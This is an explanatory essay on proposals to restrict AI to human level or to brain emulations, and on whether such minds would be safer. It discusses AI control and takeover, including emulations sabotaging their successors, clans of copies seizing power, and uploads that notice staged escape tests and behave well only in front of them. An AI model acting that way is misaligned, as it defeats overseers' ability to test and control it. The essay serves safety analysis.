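# Restricting AI to human-level or human-derived minds

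## What it would mean to limit AI to human level

Under proposals to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) to human level, developers would stop at roughly human ability, at least for a time, or would build no general minds except those derived from people. These proposals are part of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. They conflict with the declared aim of several of the largest AI companies, which is to match people at nearly all intellectual work and then surpass them. Their proponents include philosophers, computer scientists, a small AI company, members of the United States Congress and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which has a much looser kind of limit in mind.

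These people share the premise that nobody has shown how to keep a mind far beyond human ability under human control. Conjecture, in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, reports a consensus among safety researchers that no known solution would ensure the safety of AI powerful enough to transform society. OpenAI, which has commercial reasons to think otherwise, conceded in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system (one whose aims match what people want) may escape control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, asks how people can control what they can neither understand nor predict.

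The question alone does not show that an unpredictable system can't be controlled. Nobody can predict the moves of the best chess programs, since anyone who could would beat them, yet people control these programs well. Aguirre responds that a chess program is unpredictable only in its results, because it never does anything except play chess, while a general-purpose system is also unpredictable in the range of things it does. The worry therefore depends on generality as much as on ability. It reflects present ignorance about how to control such systems and does not prove that control is impossible. But that ignorance may be enough to justify a limit, since people who don't know how to control a system have a reason to wait before building it.

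The other half of the premise concerns law. Legislators wrote the rules of contract, punishment and voting for minds of roughly human ability, which other people can deter, sue and outvote. A much more capable mind might evade all of them. But the rules also depend on each person having one body and one lifetime, which a limit on ability alone would not preserve. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considered software copies of ordinary people and found that they would strain the same rules. If one copy commits a crime, it is unclear which copies a court should punish, or how "one man, one vote" would apply when a voter can make a thousand copies of himself within hours.

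### Human level and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that performs about as well as a person across most intellectual tasks. This definition is imprecise because, as Aguirre points out, people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of mental work. Intelligence also has many dimensions, so a machine will be far above people in some while still well below them in others. Aguirre prefers a series of grades. "Human-competitive" AI performs a broad range of tasks at the level of an average person. "Expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, but with limited independence. "Full" artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level without supervision.

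No human being reaches that top grade, which requires the combined abilities of a large group of leading experts. Writers may therefore use "human level" to mean the level of the median person, the specialist, or something above everybody who has ever lived, and a rule that AI must stay at human level is undefined until it specifies which. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes the lowest of these limits, a general intelligence no more capable than an average person.

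The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. The bill now before Congress to ban superintelligence covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, even if not greatly, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is close to what Aguirre calls full AGI. A ban on "superintelligence" could therefore begin just above human level or far above it, depending on who drafts it.

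Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A copy of a competent lawyer running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing group or organisation. Ten million copies of one good engineer, working on a design problem together, might amount to one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, just as people can follow a proof in geometry that a chimpanzee could not follow however long it had.

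Speed and numbers give different advantages. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching together are only a little quicker than one.

A limit on a machine's speed, its quality or the number of copies leaves the other two unlimited. A rule could cap the number of operations a machine may perform each second, so that it thinks no faster than a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend a cap of this kind, but they admit that such a machine could still be superintelligent in quality. They also have to assume limits in its software and safeguards against its buying more computing power online. The cap also wouldn't stop an owner from running a million slow machines side by side. Holding each system to the median person's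 score on a set of tests would limit quality, but untimed tests don't measure speed, and one copy's score doesn't show how many copies are running. A rule against copying would still allow a single mind of any speed or quality.

Worse, the forms may lead to one another. As *Superintelligence 5* summarizes his view, Bostrom argues that each form has a different "direct reach", the tasks it is immediately good at, but that all have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually bring about the others. For example, a fast mind of ordinary quality has a lot of time to design a better one. If Bostrom is right, limiting a single form would only delay it, for an unknown length of time.

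In the discussion under the same notes, however, one reader argued that scientific progress hardly increases with the number of scientists. By that reader's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Other readers said this was because the easy discoveries had already been made, and one asked whether anybody really expected today's progress from a scientific establishment the size it was in the 1700s. An informal count in a comment thread is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a million minds would do a million times the work of one.

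### Three proposals that are often run together

The most radical proposal allows only human-derived minds. Its main example is the upload, a person in software, which would be made by whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the technique as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The paper calls this emulation rather than simulation because the model must reproduce the brain's inner causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Researchers need not understand intelligence to do this. Hanson compares it to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it is written in. Looser versions of the proposal would also allow brain-like AI, which borrows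 the brain's design principles without copying a particular person, or models that learn to imitate people.

A rule that requires AI minds to be derived from humans does not limit how fast a mind runs, how many copies of it exist, how much its owners later edit it, or what work they give it, which might include designing other AI quite unlike a human mind.

The usual argument for human-derived minds is that they are familiar. In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon, then on the staff of the research institute now called MIRI, said uploads would be "a relatively known quantity" with human values. But she was asking whether emulation should come first, as a stepping stone. She said emulation "is not a stable state" because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Allowing only uploads would require prohibiting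 everything else, so the proposal would face all the difficulties of a ban.

A developer might instead build AI by more ordinary means and design it to stay within human abilities. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose "artificial stupidity", limits that a designer builds in so that the machine does no better than a person. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems whose bounds people can predict; despite the name, it involves no brain scanning. Design limits can constrain a particular system, whatever its origin, but they don't stop a rival from building one without them. Conjecture itself complained that most other developers were racing towards the most powerful and general AI possible. Unless the design also limits copying, the owner of a human-level system may still run it in very large numbers.

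The remaining proposal is a capability ceiling, which would forbid AI above a stated level by law or by agreement among states or companies. It would apply to everyone the law or agreement covers, whatever methods they use. Because nobody can measure an AI's ability directly, drafters use a measurable proxy such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Aguirre wants hard caps on both training compute and the computation used to run a system, so that his ceiling would also limit speed.

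The proposed limits would leave a good deal of AI development unrestricted. Aguirre objects to the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would let developers keep building what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three. He worries very little about a narrow program that outperforms every human at its single task. OpenAI's call for limits is looser still. Its limits would rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. Society would decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, so the limits could be well above human level from the start.

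People who favour "keeping AI human" may want either a ban on superintelligence or a rule that allows only uploads, and these would permit different machines. An upload that runs a thousand times faster than its original would be allowed under the uploads-only rule but very likely illegal under the ban. The ban would allow a program unlike a human mind if it had the abilities and speed of a median office worker, while the uploads-only rule would prohibit it.

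### From uploads to legislation

The idea of human-derived minds is the oldest of these, and it began as a social and economic question rather than a safety measure. In 1994, Hanson asked what would happen to wages, population and values if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write human-level software. He advised accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, rather than trying to delay them. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap followed in 2008, after an Oxford workshop that covered scanning, modelling and computing power but deferred discussion of the social consequences. The debate then turned to safety. In an informal poll at a 2009 conference, the vast majority of workshop participants thought that emulation would give a safer entrance to AGI, as Salamon recalled in the abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*. She made the case in 2011, in joint work with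 Carl Shulman, and MIRI (2014) later released the transcript. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) considered the possibility that early emulations would be neither stable nor loyal. Bostrom left the question open in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, he thought that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence, but that a second transition, from emulations to AI, might cancel the gain. The proposals for artificial stupidity (2018) and cognitive emulation (2023) concerned the design of AI itself rather than brains. Aguirre's case for legal prohibition appeared in March 2025, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bills in September 2026. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called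 on developers to agree on shared measures of progress, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI issued its own statement eight days later.

These recent proposals face a complication that Hanson could ignore, because general-purpose AI systems in late 2026 already outperform human experts on some tasks, though they fall short on others. Anyone setting a limit at human level would have to say whether developers must remove the abilities that exceed it or only stop adding to them.

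Whether any of the proposals can work depends on whether a limited mind would be safer than an unlimited one, whether anyone could build it before AI without such limits makes it irrelevant, whether anyone can measure the level at which it is supposed to stop, and whether anyone could enforce the limit against a company or government that wanted to go further. Answering these questions requires several different kinds of evidence.

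## Whether minds copied from people would be safer

Nobody has run an emulation of a human brain, so the claim that such uploads would be safer than other AI rests only on argument. In her 2011 talk, Salamon reasoned that any intelligence with goals will rearrange the world to suit them, that a smarter one can rearrange it more deeply, and that most changes that deep would kill everyone. Possible goals vary far more than human ones do, so she compared designing a powerful AI that leaves people's arrangements alone to threading a needle. An upload would already have human goals, so nobody would have to write them down.

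Minds copied from people would be safer only if copying preserves a person's motives as well as their skills. Even then, copying offers less safety than it seems to, because human goals include conquest. Salamon acknowledged this by showing a picture of marching soldiers just after she said that uploads have our values. Her case therefore depends less on uploads being good than on their being familiar enough for people to prepare for them.

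### What familiarity would buy

One way to prepare is to choose carefully whom to copy. Salamon proposed in her abstract that developers use existing knowledge of psychology to select candidates. They would also design institutions for the uploads to live in, using mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do what the designer wants. Selecting candidates this way assumes that what psychologists can measure in an ordinary person predicts how that person would behave as a thousand fast copies without a body, a condition no psychologist has studied. It also assumes that whoever runs the first project will choose candidates for their decency, though an army or a company might prefer obedience.

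Developers could also test an upload in ways they can't test a person. They could save its state, put it through a situation, then reload the saved state and try another situation, so that its memory of the first test wouldn't affect the second. Salamon suggested that they could then place well-tested uploads in carefully defined roles and get more predictable behaviour than any human organisation has managed. She illustrated the idea with the panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and called the picture dystopic. Developers would learn a lot about how an upload behaves in the situations they can stage. But they could only fake the most important one, a real chance to seize power, and a clever upload might notice. The results would also go out of date, because an upload that worked for twenty subjective years after its last test would have changed somewhat.

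The United States got the nuclear bomb four years before the next country. She argues that if the leader in an AI race had a similar lead, reached emulation first and ran its uploads at a thousand times human speed, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety, or 400 at a hundred times human speed.

For this to work, the leader must have a lot of spare computing power, spend the time on safety rather than on extending its lead, and keep the uploads from its rivals. The nuclear example is not encouraging, because spies inside the American project helped the Soviet Union catch up. An upload is a file, so a thief who copied it would get the researchers and, given enough computers, their speed as well. Finally, the work must be something that thinking alone can do. If a safety experiment involves training a large model, the training takes just as long however fast the researcher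 thinks.

Salamon saw an advantage in that wait. She cited a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The point is that faster computers let people build by brute force what they don't understand. Uploads would speed up along with the computers, so from their point of view the computers would stop improving, and they could keep better track of their experimental AI programs. Salamon wrote in the abstract that uploads would have more researcher thinking for each unit of computing power, which would favour theoretical understanding over hardware-intensive methods. Fast copies could also help to monitor later, less human AI. But an impatient upload or a rival outside the project could still use brute force on the same machines.

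She also thought that uploads might be more cautious than people, since they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one radical change in technology. That may be true of an upload with a secure future, but a copy whose owner will delete it this evening has less reason to consider the long term.

Salamon concluded only that the chances were "probably better" with emulation, and that speeding it up was worth investigating. She was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first, partly because the same research might speed up other kinds of AI.

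### When the first copies are bad ones

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the first uploads would be faithful copies of carefully chosen people. Shulman, who had worked on the 2011 case with her, questioned this a year later. Progress in emulation might be gradual, and emulations could become useful before they were sane. He imagined early emulations that loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs, which developers have altered bit by bit, often in novel ways, to improve their output. A company or state that waited for something more trustworthy would risk losing an enormous advantage to one that did not. A longer wait would make it more likely that somebody would deploy untrustworthy emulations widely.

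He suggested shortening the wait by having the untrustworthy emulations, under human supervision, do the research needed to make trustworthy ones. A trusted team of emulations with a hundredfold advantage in hardware could work about a hundred times faster than people. An untrusted team would be slower, because people thinking at ordinary speed would have to check its work for sabotage and prevent its escape.

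Suppose a project would take a human team a year, and checking the emulations' version takes a tenth as long as doing the project by hand. The emulations finish in under four days, but the checking takes more than five weeks, so the whole project goes about nine times faster rather than a hundred. That is still a large gain, which supports Shulman's view that supervised emulations could speed up research a lot. But it is only as safe as the checking. The emulations would be designing their own successors, in a science their supervisors have not mastered, and a disloyal emulation would want to leave a subtle flaw in a successor.

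### The second transition

Even if the first uploads are sane, loyal and decent, somebody may later build a more powerful AI that has nothing human about it. Bostrom therefore worries that this second transition might cancel the gain from the first, since a world that went straight to AI would face only one transition.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom examined three supposed benefits of emulation and doubted each one. People understand human performance better than an AI's, but they know less about how a modified emulation would behave, and designers can aim to make an AI understandable. Emulations might inherit human values, but this could require a more exact copy than useful work does, and human nature isn't an obviously desirable template. Emulations might also bring a slower take-off, the rise from human level to far beyond it, and so give people more time to react. But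 it isn't clear why the take-off would be slower, and a slow one makes it more likely that power ends up divided among many competing parties, which he considered a disadvantage.

Emulations could also make the later transition to AI safer. The transition should be less explosive, since the new AI would appear in a world already full of fast digital minds. Those minds would probably find the AI easier to control than humans would, because they would be closer to its level. The group leading in emulation might also have extended its lead enough to develop AI without much interference from others.

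Some invented numbers show how large these benefits would have to be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if people go straight to AI, and 10 percent from the arrival of emulations. The chance of surviving both transitions is then 0.9 × (1 − r), where r is the risk from AI once emulations exist. This beats the direct route's 70 percent only if r is below about 22 percent, so the emulations must remove roughly a quarter of the danger from AI. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the attempt at emulation produces brain-like AI instead, with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the emulations must bring r below about 11 percent. Nobody knows the real values, but for the argument to succeed, the uploads clearly must be not only decent but also much better than people at handling the transition to AI.

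Bostrom finds the case for promoting emulation stronger if one is pessimistic about people solving the control problem by themselves, and if one worries less about brain-like AI, the second transition and a world of many competing powers. The case is also stronger if one expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late. It gives someone who expects AI decades before emulation little reason to promote emulation, however safe uploads would be.

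Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted most of this analysis but favored emulation. He compared AI that programmers design from scratch, brain-like AI, and emulation of a particular person, and argued that expected safety plotted against similarity to the human brain forms a J-shaped curve. In his view, brain-like AI is less safe than designed AI because it is messier and therefore harder to align with chosen values, and it has no compassion of its own to compensate. Emulation is messier still but safer than both, because a close enough copy contains the values of the person copied. The curve illustrates Eth's assumptions rather than measured data, and emulation's place on it depends on how close a copy must be to preserve those values.

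There is some independent support for the idea that the middle of Eth's three types is the most dangerous. In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that about 96 percent of the human brain is dedicated to running learning algorithms, and that AI with such algorithms would be like "inviting a new intelligent species onto our planet". If he is right, engineers might reproduce most of what makes a brain capable and leave out whatever makes a person kind. A rule that allowed "human-derived" minds in the loose sense would then allow the most dangerous type along with the safest.

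In response to the two-transition argument, Eth argues that the later move to designed AI is the larger danger, and that uploads of intelligent and ethical people are the best available agents to handle it. Uploads could think faster than living people and give far more feedback to an AI that learns from human feedback. He wrote that if such a team couldn't build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to. This is hard to dispute as a claim about ability, but it doesn't settle whether the team would be under more pressure to hurry.

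Eth recognized that problem himself when he discussed Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of uploads. Market competition determines who is copied in that economy, which favors the most profitable workers rather than the most ethical. Hanson expected these workers to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and perhaps more law-abiding, all of which would help. But he also expected much fiercer competition, and Eth conceded that firms in such a world might treat safeguards as too expensive.

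### Power, damage and opacity

The most obvious objection to trusting uploads is that people are not reliably safe when they have great power. Eth thought an early upload was unlikely to take over the world, since seven billion beings with human-level intelligence already existed and none had managed it. But a living dictator grows old and needs soldiers, officials and engineers who could refuse to obey. Salamon warned that a single clan of uploads could take over by copying itself, and that a tyrant could keep restoring minds from a backup to stop their goals from changing. The failure of seven billion separate people is therefore weak evidence about what a million loyal copies of one person could do.

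Defenders reply that people don't behave badly by default, and that developers can select and test candidates. Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* makes this argument and proposes surrounding the upload with narrow AI programs that record its stream of thought, moderate its emotions, watch for mental illness and prevent unauthorized copying. Turchin also warns that nobody is ideal, and that a candidate who seems ideal may be a psychopath who is good at seeming so. The harder the selectors search for perfection, the more they favour people who can fake it. Turchin also suggests copying several people who can check one another. This seems a better safeguard than searching for one person good enough to trust alone, though it works only as long as they keep disagreeing.

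A less dramatic danger is that the copy is slightly wrong. Eth considers small errors tolerable because the brain is resilient to small disturbances, and he thinks psychologists and psychiatrists could help detect antisocial tendencies. People do recover from minor strokes, but an injury to the frontal lobes can change someone's character while leaving their intelligence largely intact, so a copy's ability to work is a poor sign that its conscience has survived. Some errors would also take time to show. A copy with the right electrical activity but the wrong mechanisms for forming memories might behave like the original for a minute but become a different person over a month.

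Developers who can't measure some part of the brain may be tempted to fill the gap by training the model until its output is useful. Each gap they fill this way weakens the reason for trusting the result, because the trained part comes from optimization rather than from the person.

Nobody could tell whether an upload was safe by looking inside it. It would be a black box much as a brain is, with an enormous number of connections that its makers copied without understanding. People would have to base their trust on confidence in the copying and on what the copy did afterwards. Turchin is too optimistic in arguing that an upload can't hide its thoughts because they take the form of an internal dialogue that others could record. A good deal of human thinking never becomes inner speech, people deceive themselves about their motives, and somebody would first have to work out how to read the dialogue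 from the simulated neurons.

Still, opacity counts against uploads only in comparison with an AI that people can understand. If the AI is also opaque, an upload has the advantage of resembling a mind with a known history. That advantage is greatest for a faithful copy running at ordinary speed in ordinary surroundings. It shrinks as the upload's owners make it faster, more numerous or less like the original, and those same changes would make it useful for safety work.

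### Uploads as police, and smarter people instead

Turchin would use uploads to prevent the second transition. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and that only another AI could stop people from building one. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed an "AI Nanny" for this task, a mild superintelligence that would be about as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. Critics objected that controlling the nanny would be as hard as controlling any other superintelligence. To avoid this problem, Turchin would give the job to a human upload, which would work as an operating system on most of the world's computers, watch for dangerous projects and stop them.

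His candidate would train for years in science and moral philosophy, be content to exist as many copies that others often restart, and agree to die so that technicians could scan the brain. The reward would be immortality, a form of global power and "eternal fame (or hate)". He knows of no such person and doubts that Western society would accept the sacrifice, though he suggests it might come to see the volunteer as it sees astronauts.

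Turchin thinks that the upload would be safe because it could not easily improve itself. He estimates that it would take up about 10¹⁵ bytes but have a working memory no larger than a person's, so it could not hold its own design in mind. Running it a thousand times faster would raise its performance only by roughly the logarithm of a thousand, which is about seven (natural log) or three (base 10). This conflicts with Salamon's case, because if a thousandfold speedup adds so little, four years of lead time cannot yield anything like 4,000 years' worth of safety research. If the speedup adds a great deal, the upload is much more powerful than Turchin supposes. It is difficult to see how the same upload could be both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to secure the future.

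Turchin also admits that brain scanning lags far behind other AI, so he considers substitutes. One is a working model of the human mind built from functional blocks, which he acknowledges might become the AI he wants to prevent. Another would use a group of living people instead of an upload, giving them a global surveillance system, powerful analytic software and perhaps brain stimulation, probably inside an agency such as the US National Security Agency. He considers this the most realistic option in the near term but also the less moral one, because secret services don't share humanity's general values and would probably reach global control through illegal covert operations. Instead of controlling an AI, people would then face the long-standing problem of controlling a secret police force, in this case one with no rival.

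Making people more capable would not require policing anybody. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want governments to halt work on superintelligence, have suggested using the time to make living people smarter, so that abler researchers can work on controlling AI. The methods under discussion include choosing or editing genes and connecting brains to computers. Eth proposes tiny probes that could sit inside the brain, mainly as a tool for emulation, but he adds that they might also augment living people, raise general competence and reduce the chance of a mistake in aligning AI.

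Enhancement avoids several difficulties with uploads. It creates no copy that could be inaccurate, and no separate mind whose values must match its maker's. An enhanced person has a body and a family, lives under existing law, and cannot be quickly copied in large numbers.

The drawback of enhancing humans is how long it takes. A child born from a genetically selected embryo needs more than twenty years to become a researcher, and nobody has shown that a brain implant can make a healthy person better at science. Enhancement therefore works as a plan only if a ban on more powerful AI holds for decades. It also has its own version of the second transition, since smarter people could build dangerous AI sooner as well as understand it better, and they would not necessarily be more careful.

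### What people would owe their copies

Turchin answers most of the objections he lists, but not the objection that his plan would enslave a human being in a computer simulation. That objection applies well beyond his plan, because an upload that thinks, remembers and suffers as its original did probably has the moral claims of a person, and much of the argument that uploads would be safer depends on doing things to them that nobody may do to people.

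The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) develop this conflict in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* through a story set in 2080. After a series of disasters, governments have banned AI more advanced than a certain language model. A company, OpenMind, turns to brain emulation, which the ban does not cover. It averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma, and adjusts her by trial and error. She undergoes the equivalent of several million years of processing before her mind is even as orderly as a dream.

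Once Emma is coherent, the company makes her safe. Engineers trick her into believing she has escaped, offer her false chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erase her memory when she chooses badly. They induce fear and stress whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. For office work, they return her to her most productive state, in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. Tests on groups of her copies add about ten billion more subjective years.

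Bradley and Saad count ten ways the company wrongs Emma: creating her for its own purposes, destroying her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They add that a mind with such a strange upbringing might suffer harms that people cannot imagine.

Their charge of stunting matters for any plan to keep AI at human level. OpenMind rolls back Emma's abilities whenever they grow faster than its policy allows, and blocks her from improving herself. If Emma has the interests of a person, the company needs to justify these limits to her, much as it would need to justify drugging a gifted employee to keep him average. Human-derived minds and a ceiling on ability are the two main ideas for keeping AI human, and combining them creates a moral problem that doesn't arise when the ceiling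 is placed on machines that feel nothing.

The company could plead self-defence, but it deletes many versions of Emma before they threaten anyone, and it created the danger itself. It could compensate her with pleasure, but a man who punches a colleague still wrongs her even if he once got her a pay rise, and giving a later copy a happy life does nothing for an earlier one that the company deleted. It could save backups instead of deleting her, but it would still have to decide what to do with them later. Or it could argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, the companies themselves create the race they use as an excuse.

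Consent looks more promising, at least for uploads of a single volunteer. Emma inherits no one's consent, but a volunteer could agree in advance to be tested and restarted, and the upload would remember agreeing. An accurate scan would also spare the upload the millions of years of repair in Emma's story. Her story is therefore harsher than an ideal upload's would be, and Bradley and Saad say they don't offer it as a prediction. But the early copies that Shulman feared would need this kind of repair. The upload might also withdraw its consent, as volunteers in medical trials may do at any time. Informed consent is also hard to combine with tests that depend on deception, because an upload that knows which escape routes are fake will behave well in front of them and the developers will learn little.

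Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more, and unreasonable to put the probability that her interests match an ordinary person's below 1 percent. Even for someone who doubts that software can feel anything, a 1 percent chance is serious at this scale, because 1 percent of ten billion subjective years is a hundred million years, or more than a million human lifetimes. People can think such a risk needs a justification without deciding everything by expected value.

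The argument for safety and the moral objection also both depend on how closely an upload reproduces a person. The closer the copy, the better the reason to trust its values, and the stronger its claim not to be confined, reset or deceived. A crude copy might have a weaker claim, but its human origin would then be less of a reason to trust it. Salamon accepted that moral objections might rule out the controlled roles and repeated tests she described, but thought that some benefits would remain, such as easier coordination and longer horizons. Developers could also still choose whom to copy, and they would keep the lead time if the uploads worked on safety willingly. But without the controlled roles and tests, they would lose their best means of finding out whether they had chosen well.

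Bradley and Saad don't claim that aligning such minds ethically is impossible. They would prefer a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI and emulations until there is an adequate plan for safety and ethical treatment, though they concede this may be unrealistic. Failing that, they tentatively suggest banning designs that show the main signs of consciousness, funding research on which systems have moral interests, and legally protecting those that might. They also propose a tax that would rise with the strength of a system's signs of moral status and with how badly it is treated. An accurate upload in a testing programme like Emma's would score close to the maximum on both.

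## Why human-level software can act beyond human level

The plans for safe uploads rely on selecting and testing one mind, but the owner of a useful upload would probably want more than one. The owner of a mind in software can copy it, run it faster, have the copies work together and edit them. Only editing makes any single mind cleverer than the person it came from, so a limit on individual ability would still allow the other three. This is the main theoretical objection to any human-level limit, and it applies equally to scanned brains and ordinary AI.

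Salamon gave copying, speed and easier coordination as reasons to expect rapid change from AGI in general. She also called emulation "not a stable state" because whoever held the emulation's file could edit it to try variations on the brain, as evolution had done.

### Many copies, running fast

A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to train one for a decade or more, but the owner of a trained upload can copy it. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an economy based on this difference, in which an employer trains one em (his word for a brain emulation) to do a job, then copies it a million times to create a workforce. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson expects only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, to supply the originals. Most would be among the most productive people alive, and each might have billions of copies.

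If a rule limited AI to the best human performance, employers could fill every post with a copy of whoever does that job best, which no human society has been able to do.

How quickly the copies multiply depends on the supply of computers. Salamon pointed out that if the software is the last thing needed, and computers have been accumulating in the meantime, there could be billions of copies soon after the first. If each early copy needs its own supercomputer, the number of copies can grow only as fast as factories build the machines.

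A program can also move to a faster computer, which a brain can't. Hanson considers speeds up to a thousand times human, at which an em does almost three years of thinking in one day. At a good deal of office work, such an em will beat a person who has only the day. Reason's reviewer concludes that it always will, which is too strong, because three years of thought won't supply a missing fact or talent. High speed is expensive, because processors waste more energy the faster they run, so an owner whose work divides easily may prefer more, slower copies.

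Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one competent engineer at ten times human speed. Each copy is faster than the engineer but no more skilled. In a calendar year, each copy does ten years of work, so together they do 10,000 person-years, or about 250 forty-year careers.

The total could be higher still if the copies never worked tired. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested saving an emulation at its most productive moment, starting a copy from that state for each short task and deleting it afterwards. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An employee works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so copies that always start rested and work around the clock could raise the total from 10,000 person-years to about 44,000.

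### Whether copies would work as one

Many emulations would presumably object to being deleted after an hour. Shulman's paper is about groups that wouldn't, which he calls superorganisms. Their members are related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. He doesn't think this requires an exotic psychology. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other candidates for emulation might care more about a cause than about their own survival, as some soldiers do.

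Copies made from one saved state also start with the same loyalties, so the owner can test them once for all the copies. The loyalties stay the same if each copy agrees to be deleted before its experiences change it. Shulman imagined an army, a police force and a civil service staffed in this way. He also imagined a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy, and retaliation kills 90 percent of the aggressor's inhabitants. Ordinary people would consider that a catastrophe, but a superorganism made of such copies could replace its losses from saved files.

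Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that people who share all their values can still coordinate badly, and that both species and firms keep close loyalty to small scales because it is burdensome at large ones. Copies that don't live long enough to diverge also don't specialise. The single version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best version for that task, and nobody knows how to merge what different copies have learned. He thought that contracts, property and trade would secure most of the gains Shulman described, but granted that copies of one highly trained em could work together somewhat more easily.

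Hanson has the stronger argument about whether one clan would take over the world. But the engineer's 1,000 copies only need to divide up work about as well as a good company does, which doesn't require them to be a superorganism. Hanson's reply gives no reason to doubt that they could do this.

### Trying variations and keeping the best

Nobody designed the brain to be easy to modify, and Salamon compared it to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part tends to break another. The owner of a software copy of a brain could still improve it without understanding it, as farmers bred better cattle before anyone knew about genes. They would make many copies, change each one slightly, test them all, and repeat the process with the best one. Shulman described giving thousands or millions of copies different training, and altering the software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic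 differences. He expected most of the alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the method works only if the owner can delete the failures.

Small gains could add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alterations lower a copy's output by 1 percent on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 1,000 copies would then be about 2.2 percent better than its parent. Fifty rounds of this selection would roughly triple output, since 1.022⁵⁰ is about 3. If each round took a month of testing in the copies' own time, copies running at ten times human speed would finish in five calendar months, and the owner would have discarded 49,950 of them. This assumes that good alterations keep turning up and that the tests measure the right thing. A test of output does not measure kindness or honesty, and Salamon warned that edited brains "can become inhuman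 fast".

A careful developer could go slowly, letting each improved generation spend years of its own time studying how to make the next change safely, or could stop after a few rounds. Neither would help much unless everyone else able to edit uploads also held back. The people doing the editing may also not be careful, because someone who agrees to have thousands of damaged copies made of himself is probably willing to take risks.

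Shulman explained why owners who showed restraint would lose out in the market. Owners would go on making copies until an emulation's wage just covered the rent on its computer. At that point a lineage with even a modest advantage could outbid the others for hardware, and the others could no longer afford to run. One country could forbid this, but if its rivals' economies were doubling every few weeks, it would soon have to abandon the rule or be at their mercy. He thought the only way out was a "singleton", some form of global governance strong enough to control the competition. A company with a monopoly on emulation could also go slowly, though everyone else would then have to trust it.

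Much of this depends on Hanson's figure for the growth rate. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year, and no country could choose to stay out of that competition. If doubling took a year, countries would have time to negotiate. The faster figure is hard to believe because new computers need factories and power stations. A reviewer at Econlib (2016), who otherwise admires Hanson, accepted ems for the sake of argument but still found the book's reasoning about them not very rigorous. The argument about competition still holds if growth is slower, but it is less urgent.

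### What brings the total down

The 10,000 person-years in the example are a measure of effort, and several things stand between effort and results.

Some work must be done in sequence. If a proof has twenty steps that each take a person six months, and each step depends on the one before, a single copy running at ten times human speed finishes it in a year. The other 999 copies can't shorten that, although they could try different proofs.

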